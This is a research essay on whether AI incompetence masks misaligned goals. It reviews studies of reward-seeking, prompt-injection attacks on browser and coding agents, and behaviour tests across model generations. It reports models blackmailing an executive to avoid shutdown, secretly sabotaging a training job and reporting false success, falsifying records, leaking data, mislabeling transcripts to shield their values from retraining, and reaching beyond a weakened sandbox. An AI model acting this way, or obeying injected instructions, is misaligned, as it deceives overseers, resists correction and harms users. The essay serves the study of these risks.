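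- **Continuity.** The researchers compared separately trained networks. They did not take one agent with a known wrong goal and make it more skilful.
- **Frequency.** They chose the nine rewards to illustrate different kinds of mistake, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail.

The networks were also specialized and had no general knowledge. A modern language model driving the car could probably infer that nobody wants it to park on the slip road, but it might still not merge.

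The researchers also tested whether a monitor could spot the harmful strategies by comparing a network's actions with those of a smaller, trusted one. Every monitor scored below 60% in at least one case, compared with 50% for guessing. These were simple first attempts, but the results suggest that a change large enough to ruin the outcome may not make the individual steps look unusual.

### Language models that side with the grader

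Language models can learn a proxy goal that is harder to expose than running right. An agent that runs to the wall loses reward when the coin is moved. During a language model's reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores its work, and the model may come to pursue high scores instead of what its developers want. If such a model correctly predicts what the grader will score highly, it does well on every training task, however varied the tasks are.

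Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, devised a way to detect this. The work was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception and other dangerous behaviour in AI models. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To measure it, they changed those beliefs:

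1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, about a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents.
3. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped the two preferences.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared them.

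**grader gap = rate of X when the grader wants X and the other authority doesn't − rate of X when the grader doesn't want X and the other authority does**

X can be any behaviour that is easy to count, such as using double quotation marks in code. The gap is positive if the model tends to side with the grader. The conflict is needed because a helpful model told only that the grader liked double quotation marks might infer that users liked them too. The researchers put the information in training documents because models can recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. In a transcript from the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, GPT-5.5 treated such a conflict as a test and sided with the user.

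They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run. The run trained capabilities only, with no safety training, so none of these versions is the o3 that the public used. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, although the strength of the trend varied between tests. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership and didn't mention the grader, the results changed comparatively little over the run.

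The researchers then applied the method to honesty. In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it can't finish its coding task without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise. In each column, the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
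|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading the documents as it did after reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task. It became honest when the documents said the grader rewarded honesty, even though they also said the company's leaders wanted the task finished. Its good behaviour therefore depended heavily on what it thought would score well. A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

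There is good evidence that the method measures what it is meant to. The researchers trained three models, each to please a known authority (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership), and the method identified the right authority for each model on a set of short programming tasks. In a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward, the average gap was 86 points, up from 33 in the original model. The gap changed much less in a weaker cheater.

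It is less clear why the gap grew during o3's training. The most obvious explanation is that the model came to care more about the grader, so its goal got worse as its skills improved. This would be more troubling than masking, which requires only that a wrong goal stay the same. But the early version may have been just as inclined to please the grader and worse at applying what it had read to the task. In that case, its inability hid the inclination, as the masking argument predicts. Results comparing users with leadership stayed steady, but they don't settle the question, because a model with no preference between those two would show little gap however well it applied the documents.

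Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of coding and honesty tasks they tested. They also can't rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents favoured one authority. Since the run had no safety training, it shows what capability training can do on its own rather than what a finished product will do.

### How training spreads a trait

The o3 experiment measured a change but did not explain what in the training caused it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for explaining such changes. A trait here is a feature of behaviour that researchers can count, such as mentioning the grader. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

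The basic logic of selection is easiest to see in the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies to language models. In its simplest form, for one round of selection, it is:

**change in a trait's frequency = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward**

The covariance is positive if answers with the trait earn more than average, and negative if they earn less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a model's answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. Of the correct answers, 40% mention the grader, compared with 10% of the wrong ones. The calculation then has four steps:

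1. Overall, 25% of answers mention the grader.
2. Of all answers, 20% both mention the grader and earn the reward. If the two were unrelated, the figure would be 25% × 50%, or 12.5%.
3. The covariance is the difference, 0.20 − 0.125 = 0.075.
4. Dividing by the average reward of 0.5 gives a change of 0.15.

If the next round copied only the rewarded answers, mentions of the grader would rise from 25% to 40%. The paper calls this hitchhiking, because the mentions didn't affect the reward and spread only because they happened to accompany correct answers. In its toy experiment, traits that correlated with reward became more common even though they didn't affect it, and traits with a negative correlation became rarer. A trait that no answer displayed could not spread.

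Real training makes many small adjustments to a model instead of copying answers, and an adjustment for one task can change the model's behaviour on others. The simple equation leaves this out, so it explains the direction of selection better than it explains the behaviour of a whole model.

The equation complicates the masking argument, which treats the attempt rate and the completion rate as separate quantities. Suppose an agent tries to cheat an automatic check in 2% of training runs and works honestly in the rest. The check doesn't distinguish cheating from honest work, so it rewards success by either method equally.

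| Cheating succeeds | Honest work succeeds | Attempt rate after one round |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 50% | 3.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 2% |

While the agent is bad at cheating, training makes it try less often. If it becomes good at cheating before it becomes good at the work, the same training makes it cheat more. Greater skill can therefore increase how often the agent tries to cheat as well as how often it succeeds. This danger is greatest on tasks that are hard to do but easy to fake. If the agent's skill at honest work keeps up, cheating has no advantage in training, and if developers can catch and penalize successful cheating, it should become less frequent.

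Apollo Research's framework also predicts that more varied training, for the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, an online post about a simple mathematical model, reaches a similar hypothesis. Suppose a model trains for 1,000 runs split evenly across ten environments, each with its own trick for earning reward. Each trick can work in only 100 runs. With 100 environments, each trick can work in only ten runs, but working out what the grader rewards can help in all 1,000.

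In CoinRun, by contrast, variety improved the agent's goal, because running right failed to earn reward once the coin moved. Variety weakens a proxy only if the proxy sometimes fails in this way, and pleasing the grader succeeds wherever the model can tell what the grader rewards. Doing what users intend also works across many environments, so variety alone doesn't determine which of the two the model learns. Reward-seeking has the advantage on tasks where the grader rewards something that users wouldn't want.

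### Good behaviour that carried over

Alignment training can carry over too, sometimes from surprisingly different material. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) placed Anthropic's models in fictional dilemmas where they could further a goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs. It couldn't have read about the scenarios during its initial training on text, which ended before Anthropic published them.

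The researchers then gave copies of the model different kinds of extra training. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models process.

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with better ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
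| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice training resembled the test the least. A user described a situation in which breaking a rule or evading oversight would help with a reasonable goal, and the model, which had no tools and nothing of its own at stake, wrote a thoughtful reply. Yet this worked about as well as 28 times as much training on situations that closely resembled the test.

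Training on similar dilemmas lowered the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best in those audits. The researchers report a similar pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas.

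The reasons in the examples seem to have mattered more than the topic. To prepare the advice, Claude drafted each reply and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting step, misbehaviour was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. The researchers think explaining why an action is right teaches principles a model can apply elsewhere, though they acknowledge they don't fully understand why their methods work.

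In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also cut the rate of blackmail, from 65% to 19%, though few of the stories resembled the test. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. As in CoinRun, the same training behaviour was compatible with more than one goal, but here the developers could influence which goal the model learned.

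These results are evidence that good behaviour can spread beyond the situations where a model learned it. They also fit Millidge's suggestion that alignment needs relatively little data once a model understands what people want. They are weaker evidence about what happens as models become more capable. The experiments mainly used small and mid-sized Claude models. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale, although they saw improvements after applying them to every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards.

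The later reinforcement learning was also the kind most likely to preserve good behaviour, because it rewarded models for being harmless. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. By contrast, the o3 run that Højmark and colleagues studied included capability training but no safety training. The two studies are therefore compatible, and neither shows which kind of training has more influence when a model receives both.

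Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement is based on experience, not a controlled comparison, but it comes from the same company and reflects work with newer models.

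The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models on test-like dilemmas, most of the training either did little or failed to carry over to the audits, and a small change to how they prepared the advice removed nearly all of the advice's benefit. If good transfer depends on such details, alignment training could often generalize poorly even though some of it generalizes well. Reward-seeking might be part of the reason. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that alignment training carries over less well when models are more aware of their graders, perhaps because the models learn little beyond what the grader rewards in that setting.

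Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers who rely on written reasoning to find out why a model behaved well may therefore learn less from newer models. Comparing a model's behaviour under different beliefs, as in the o3 experiment, avoids some of this difficulty because it doesn't depend on the model's explanation.

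A closer test of the masking argument would start with a model that has a known wrong goal. Researchers could continue capability training on several copies, add alignment training to some, and track how often each copy attempted the wrong goal and how often it succeeded as it improved. If successes rose faster than attempts fell, even in the copies with alignment training, that would support the argument's least tested premise. The result would still depend on how closely the planted goal resembled one that a model acquires by accident, since a planted goal may be easier or harder to remove.

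## Security tests in which an attacker supplies the wrong goal

Researchers can also give an agent a known wrong goal without training the agent to pursue it. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that an agent will read while working for someone else, such as emails, documents or code repositories (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a forum, and one comment contains instructions to send the user's files to a stranger. If the agent obeys, it is pursuing a goal its user never gave it. Anthropic explains that agents that use a web browser are especially exposed because any page or advertisement can carry instructions and the agent can take many actions in response.

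These attacks are a useful test of the masking argument because the researchers know the wrong goal and don't have to infer it from the agent's behaviour. They can therefore count attempts and completions separately, which gives them two of the factors in the loss formula. Security papers usually report a success rate, the share of all runs in which the attacker succeeds. This rate is the attempt rate multiplied by the completion rate.

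### Agents that obeyed the attacker and failed

Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues ran an early test of this kind at Meta (*WASP*, 2025). They built working copies of Reddit and of GitLab, a site where programmers share code, and gave agents easy jobs such as commenting on a post. The attacker could add posts and comments, like any other user, but couldn't change the sites themselves. The researchers wrote 21 attacker goals, such as deleting the user's project, and combined them with different user tasks and styles of attack to make 84 test cases.

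A language model read each agent's reasoning and judged whether the attack had diverted it from the user's task. A program then checked the website to see whether the agent had achieved the attacker's goal. Attacks diverted agents in 17% to 86% of cases, depending on the model and its setup, but agents achieved the attacker's goal in at most 17%. The counts below come from the published percentages.

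| Model | Cases in which the attack diverted it (of 84) | Cases in which it achieved the attacker's goal | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28 | 2 | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 43 | 2 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 42 | 3 | 7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 72 | 14 | 19% |

The researchers called this "security through incompetence". They reviewed GPT-4o's actions by hand and found that its first action served the attacker in nearly half of the cases. After that it often clicked on irrelevant parts of the page, even when, according to its reasoning, it was pursuing the attacker's goal. In one run it opened the user's account settings, where the attacker wanted it to make the profile public. It then returned to its original task without changing anything, and could no longer find the page it was supposed to comment on.

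Incompetence doesn't explain the whole gap between attempts and successes. Sometimes GPT-4o returned to the user's task and ignored the attack, which a more skilled agent might also do. The comparison with o1 is also imperfect, because o1 ran in different software that showed it some of its earlier steps, while GPT-4o saw only the current page. Better software makes an agent more competent, but o1's result can't be credited to the model alone.

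Counting attempts is a poor substitute for counting successes, as one variation shows. When the researchers moved o1's operating instructions to a different kind of message, the attack diverted o1 in 49 cases, down from 72, but o1 still achieved the attacker's goal in 13 cases, down from 14. Nearly all the reduction was in failed attempts, although these numbers are small.

### Attempts and successes on a whole computer

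In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave agents control of a Linux computer connected to copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site. In each test, the user asked the agent to look something up on one of these sites and act on it, for example by installing software. The attacker's instructions were mixed in with the genuine ones on the site. The researchers combined nine user tasks with 24 attacker goals and made four variations of each pair, for a total of 864 cases.

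In the main experiment, each agent started on the page that contained the attack, so it couldn't avoid the attack by getting lost on the way. It had ten steps and three tries at each case. The researchers counted an attempt or a success if it happened in any of the three tries.

| Agent | Attempted the attacker's goal | Succeeded | Successes ÷ attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% | 72% |
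| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 41.4% | 64% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59.0% | 39.3% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.4% | 31.2% | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% | 67% |
| OpenAI's Operator, user approves everything | 47.8% | 30.9% | 65% |
| OpenAI's Operator, user stops suspicious actions | 14.1% | 7.6% | 54% |

As the masking argument predicts, the newer computer-use version of Claude attempted the attacker's goal less often than the older one but achieved it more often. But in the ordinary versions of the same two models, attempts and successes both fell slightly from the older to the newer. The ten-step limit may also explain some of the older computer-use version's failures, because the computer-use versions made one click or keystroke per step, while the ordinary versions could combine several actions.

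The same model can succeed at an attacker's easy goals and fail at harder ones. On the forum, GPT-4o attempted 88% of the attacks that involved stealing files and succeeded in none of them. It attempted 95% of the attacks that involved tampering with the computer, such as deleting a file, and succeeded in 90%. Tampering could take a single command, whereas stealing a file meant finding it, copying its contents and posting them online. GPT-4o attempted both kinds of attack at similar rates, which suggests that the attempted thefts failed because it lacked the skill to complete them.

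Operator has safeguards that ask the user to confirm critical actions and warn them when it detects a possible attack. Attacks succeeded in 7.6% of cases when the researchers assumed that users would always step in, and in 30.9% when they assumed that users would approve everything. The protection therefore depended on users paying attention. Separate detection tools did little to help, as the best one tested spotted only 30% of a set of high-risk attacks.

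### Five Claude models on the same tasks

Liao and colleagues then tested a wider range of models on 50 of the cases. This time the agents started from the beginning of the task and had to find the page with the attack themselves. The researchers read each run and recorded how it ended.

| Model | Never reached the attack | Ignored it | Recognized it | Tried and failed | Succeeded | Completion rate |
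|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 25 of 50 (50%) | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 24 of 50 (48%) | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 38 of 46 (83%) | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 of 50 (50%) | 100% |

Sonnet 3.7 completed 25 of its 32 attempts, Opus 4.5 completed 38 of 39 and Opus 4.6 completed all 25. The completion rate for Sonnet 4.5 is less certain because it stopped abruptly in ten runs and the published counts leave another three unexplained. If all ten stops interrupted an attempt, its completion rate would be 67%. The results for Opus 4.5 cover only 46 tasks, but even if it had resisted the attack in the other four, its success rate would still be the highest, at 76%.

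Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.6 both achieved the attacker's goal in 50% of runs, but for different reasons. Sonnet 3.7 reached the attack in 70% of runs, pursued the attacker's goal in 91% of those, and completed 78% of its attempts. Opus 4.6 always reached the attack and completed every attempt, but it pursued the attacker's goal in only half of its runs. An agent with Opus 4.6's skill and Sonnet 3.7's readiness to obey would have succeeded in about 91% of runs, compared with about 27% for an agent with Sonnet 3.7's skill and Opus 4.6's readiness to obey.

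Lack of skill explained 22 of Sonnet 3.7's 25 harmless runs, in which it either never found the page or botched the attempt. It explained none of Opus 4.6's harmless runs. On these tasks, incompetence stopped preventing harm, and recognition of the attack partly took its place. The rise in harmful runs from 50% with Sonnet 3.7 to 83% with Opus 4.5 is good evidence for the masking argument's fourth premise, that completion can improve faster than training reduces attempts. The fall back to 50% with Opus 4.6 is evidence that this need not last. Opus 4.5 already completed nearly every attempt, so any improvement in resisting the attack directly reduced harm.

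The researchers chose these 50 tasks because earlier agents had fallen for them most often, so the percentages are far higher than they would be for a typical attack. The choice probably also understates the growth in skill, because it favours tasks that the older agents could complete. The attacks stayed the same while the models improved, whereas an attacker facing Opus 4.6 would presumably write new ones.

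Attempt rates depend heavily on the attack. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 only 4.7% of the time. Opus 4.5 was more robust than its rivals in this benchmark, although it was the most vulnerable model in the other comparison.

Gray Swan's attackers could also try repeatedly, and their success rate against Opus 4.5 rose to 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, these figures would be about 38% and 99%, so some situations must have been much harder to exploit than others. The attempt rate in a security test therefore depends partly on the attacker, so it is a poor estimate of how often an agent would adopt a wrong goal without one.

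### Resistance in the browser and in coding

Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, tested whether attacks described in earlier papers still worked on newer models. Saban rewrote the attacks by hand and tried them on agents using eight specially built websites, including a bank, a shop and an email service. No attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 in 140 runs on tasks with several steps, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.6%. Saban left out one banking task because its expected answer no longer matched the page. With that task included, attacks succeeded in 2 of 158 runs.

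The resistance seems to come from the models' training, not their instructions. Sonnet 4.6 still resisted when instructed to follow any notices on the page. An automated attacker that adjusted its text after each failure also failed in all 100 runs, although it had only five tries at each combination of task and attack. Saban expects stronger automated attackers to do better.

An agent's incompetence can easily produce a misleading attack success rate of zero in this kind of test. GPT-4o, which Saban also tried, could not complete any of the multi-step tasks even without an attack, because it kept clicking the same spot without typing anything. For one set of attacks, Saban therefore also reported results using only the tasks that the newer models could complete without an attack. The attacks succeeded in none of the 28 runs, so the models' resistance was real at least in those cases.

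The same two models did much worse in the coding tests. The attacker's instructions were in a skill file, a document that tells a coding agent how to do a certain kind of work. A developer might get one from a colleague or download it from a marketplace. The attacker's goals included stealing passwords and copying the developer's code.

| Model | Browser attacks | Most effective coding attack | All coding attacks tested |
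|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 140 for both models together | 40 of 40 | 40 of 120 (33%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 140 for both models together | 79 of 100 | 227 of 340 (67%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Not tested | 96 of 100 | 264 of 300 (88%) |

This result could be read as skill transferring further than safety training, as Soares's claim would predict, because the models were competent in both settings but resisted attacks in only one. Saban suggests that developers have concentrated on browser attacks, which researchers have studied more, and cites Anthropic's figures for a demanding browser test, in which attacks succeeded 49.36% of the time against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29% against Sonnet 4.6. That improvement evidently did not carry over in full to the other setting.

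However, developers train these models extensively on coding, so their coding skill didn't have to transfer from another setting. The comparison is reasonable evidence that resistance learned in one setting can fail in another, but it doesn't show that skills would have transferred better under the same conditions. To show that, researchers would need to test the models in a setting that neither their skills training nor their safety training had covered.

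The gap might also exist because an agent has more reason to obey a skill file, which is supposed to tell it what to do, than a web page, which is only something to read. Saban correctly replies that in both cases an honest user relies on material from a stranger, but legitimate and illegitimate instructions are still harder to tell apart in a skill file. In coding, Sonnet 4.6 had a serious weakness to one attack method, which worked in all 40 runs, but it resisted the other two methods in all 80 of theirs.

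Coding is sometimes the more resistant setting. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the figure rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Saban reported the opposite pattern in a closely related model. Resistance is clearly uneven, but neither result supports a general ranking of the two settings.

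GPT-5.4-mini, the smallest model in Saban's coding test, also complicates the masking argument because it did what the attacker wanted more often than GPT-5.4, despite being less capable. Once an attack is easy enough for a weak model to carry out, the model's lack of skill no longer protects anyone, and its poorer judgement may make it more likely to obey the attacker.

### Results from the second half of 2026

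Some newer models resist these attacks much better. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model's largest gains in agent safety were in resisting prompt injection, across coding, computer use and browser use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that on a Gray Swan benchmark the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Developers can evidently make an agent much less likely to attempt an attacker's goal without making it less capable.

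Progress elsewhere is less consistent. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, tested models from several companies, and about a fifth of its attacks succeeded on average. The success rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano. The drop from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 looks like better resistance. GPT-5-Nano's even lower rate could mean that it resisted the attacks or that it was bad at carrying them out, and the success rate alone doesn't show which.

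Another October paper, *I-HITL* (2026), found clear signs of masking in weaker models. It tested ten models on three attacks. Removing a spending limit and stealing login details each worked at least once against seven models, but taking over an account, which required more steps, worked against only five. Some of the open Qwen and DeepSeek models tried to carry out the attacker's task but failed, particularly at the account takeover, so the attack success rates understated how vulnerable these models were. Among the GPT and Gemini models, however, the more advanced ones were generally more resilient, and no attack succeeded against a Claude model.

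*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports the opposite trend for attacks that take effect only later in a conversation. The two most capable models it tested carried out between seven and nine of the nine attacker goals, while smaller open models were vulnerable to very few. The Qwen models refused most of the attacks, often describing them as phishing. They were safe on those goals because they recognized the attack, so this isn't evidence of masking, in which a model is safe because it lacks the skill to carry out the attack.

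In November, *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) examined coding agents whose actions have physical effects. GPT-6 Astra never refused, and it reached an unsafe outcome in 72% of runs at low reasoning effort, 75% at medium and 94% at high. The paper concludes that a more capable agent is more likely to complete a harmful task. This is close to a direct test of masking, since only the model's reasoning effort changed.

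Most of that increase did not come from prompt injection, though. The tests also included harmful requests from users and checks of the agent's general reliability. The success rate of indirect injections stayed between 82% and 91% across all the models and settings. GPT-6 Astra probably had only about 36 runs at each setting, judging from the percentages, so the small difference between low and medium effort could easily be chance. The larger rise at high effort is more convincing, but it mainly concerns harm that users requested.

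Many current tests can't distinguish whether an agent pursues an attacker's goal from whether it completes that goal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded tasks and gave each attack a goal that the agent could accomplish in a single turn. This is a sensible way to test whether an agent will obey an attacker, but it removes most of the ways the agent could fail after obeying. The report also warns against comparing models closely, because Gray Swan had trained its automated attacker against Claude models. To track masking in newer agents, testers would need longer attacker goals, since current models almost always complete short ones.

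### Why an attacker's goal is different from an agent's own

These tests are good evidence about how an agent's skill affects whether it completes a task. Deleting a project takes the same steps whether the attacker or the agent wants it gone, so an agent that can delete it for an attacker can also delete it for its own reasons. The tests cannot show whether agents have wrong goals of their own, because the researchers supplied the goal.

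An agent that obeys an attacker may not have a wrong goal in the usual sense. In both *WASP* and *RedTeamCUA*, the planted text presented the attacker's action as a necessary part of the user's task. An agent that believed this could have been trying to help the user throughout, like Christiano's assistant who buys the wrong fruit. In that case, the agent would have failed because of poor judgement, and improving its judgement would fix the problem.

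Recognizing an attack is also a form of competence. Opus 4.6 was better than Sonnet 3.7 both at carrying out the attacker's instructions and at noticing that they were an attack. The second improvement offset the first because the instructions came from someone else and conflicted with the user's request. An agent with a wrong goal of its own would have no outside instructions to notice, so being better at spotting attacks would give it no reason to stop.

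An agent might also pursue its own goal more persistently than an attacker's. In *WASP*, some agents began following the attacker's instructions but drifted back to the user's task, which they could still see. A goal learned in training would be present from the first step, and the agent might not drift from it. If so, completion rates for an attacker's goals could underestimate how often an equally skilled agent would achieve its own.

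## Behaviour tests and risk assessments across model generations

When no attacker supplies a wrong goal, testers have to put an agent in a situation where it might adopt one and count how often it does. Repeating the test on successive models helps show whether agents are adopting wrong goals more often. Developers then combine the results with evidence about how much damage their models could do if they tried.

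### Blackmail and performance targets

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several companies. In its best-known scenario, a model managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The main results exclude OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini because these models often misunderstood the scenario. This was sensible, since a model that doesn't realize it is about to be shut down has no motive for blackmail, and its good record would reflect confusion.

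*AgentMisalignment* (Naik, Quinn and colleagues, 2025) gave agents opportunities to avoid oversight, resist shutdown, hide their abilities or seek power. More capable models misbehaved more on average, which is consistent with misdirected goals growing along with skill. But the personality given in an agent's instructions sometimes mattered more than the choice of model, so changing the prompt could affect behaviour more than moving to a new model generation.

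ODCV-Bench (2025) tests whether agents break rules under pressure to perform. Each of its 40 scenarios sets a performance target that conflicts with a legal, ethical or safety rule. One version of each scenario orders the agent to achieve the result, while the other only gives it an incentive, which helps to separate obedience from initiative. Violation rates for the 12 models ranged from 1.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 71.4% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with nine models between 30% and 50%. Opus and Gemini were both among the most capable models available, so capability alone didn't determine how often a model broke the rules. Models often judged their own actions unethical when asked about them separately, which makes an honest mistake a less likely explanation.

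### Anthropic's scenarios from summer 2026

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) followed up the blackmail study with new simulations. An AI auditor played the people in each scenario, and GPT-5.5 classified the results of 20 runs per model.

In one scenario, an agent works on a fictional project to remove a model's internal representations of introspection, after the project lead has overruled its objection. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that if it cancelled the job, the team would notice and restart it, so it secretly replaced the data the job needed with zeros. The job ran for three hours and removed nothing, but Gemini reported it as successful. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions.

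Gemini interfered without permission in 19 of its 20 runs and hid it in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The other ten models all interfered openly at times, but none hid it in any of their 200 runs. Gemini's sabotage took skill. A less capable agent with the same objection might only have managed to cancel the job, which the team would have seen. But skill doesn't explain why Gemini behaved differently, because the ten models that hid nothing included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are also strong programmers.

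In a second scenario, a startup founder has paid himself $35,000 and wants to hide it from investors. DeepSeek V4 altered the company's records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Opus 4.8 in one. Lynch and colleagues call this harmful compliance, because the wrong goal comes from the user. In some other runs, GPT-5.5 noticed the fraud and overreached, sending information from the founder's laptop to the company's lawyer and then warning investors after the founder had told it to stop.

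In a third scenario, an agent at an AI company believes that its employer is misreporting a safety result. The researchers counted how often the agent itself leaked confidential information. The table compares four successive versions of Claude Opus in all three scenarios.

| Behaviour, out of 20 runs | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interfered with the training job | 8 | 13 | 2 | 5 |
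| Altered records to hide the payment | 2 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Leaked confidential information | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

None of these rates rises or falls steadily. Opus 4.6 misbehaved most overall and the two later versions misbehaved less, which is some evidence that training can reduce attempts while capability grows. But the samples are small. A model that misbehaved 10% of the time would show no misbehaviour in 20 runs about one time in eight.

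The researchers also searched for scenarios that produced misbehaviour and adjusted them against particular models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A low rate for another model might mean only that nobody had looked for a version of the scenario that would make it misbehave. The rates show that these behaviours recur, but they are a poor basis for ranking models.

### A wrong answer that takes no skill

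The fourth experiment is especially useful because weak and strong models can misbehave in it equally easily. Each model read 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as one to support mass surveillance, and had to label whether Sonnet had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant".

The researchers told the models that developers would use transcripts with this label to train future models not to behave the same way. A truthful label would therefore help remove a refusal that the model might approve of. Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in 62.2% of its 90 attempts, Opus 4.7 in 83.3%, Opus 4.8 in 74.4% and Mythos Preview in 85.6%. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the false label would discourage refusals, Mythos Preview's rate fell to 16.7% and Opus 4.8's to 3.3%. The transcripts and the correct answer were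 the same, so the labels evidently depended on the effect the models expected them to have.

Greater capability didn't reduce this behaviour, but a clearer instruction did. When the researchers spelled out that even an ethical refusal counted as non-compliance, Mythos Preview gave the wrong label only 6.7% of the time. In most of the other cases it declined to give a label, which Anthropic's constitution for Claude permits. Models from other companies gave the wrong label only 1.1% to 14.4% of the time in the original test, though the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models in particular tend to defend.

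Inability did affect one measurement. Opus 4.8 first scored 50.0% because it sometimes reached its length limit while still reasoning and never answered. With a higher limit, its rate rose to 74.4%. More of its attempts now reached a label, though its preference had presumably not changed.

### The weakened sandbox

Anthropic found a much clearer fall in another test, in which it deliberately weakened a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) to see whether models would reach beyond it. According to Help Net Security's November 2026 article on the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

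A model could score well on this test because it lacked the skill to find the credentials. That is unlikely to explain Mythos 5.2's result, because its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, already matched or exceeded Mythos 5 on Anthropic's internal cybersecurity tests. The fall therefore probably reflects a change in what the model was willing to do, at least under test conditions.

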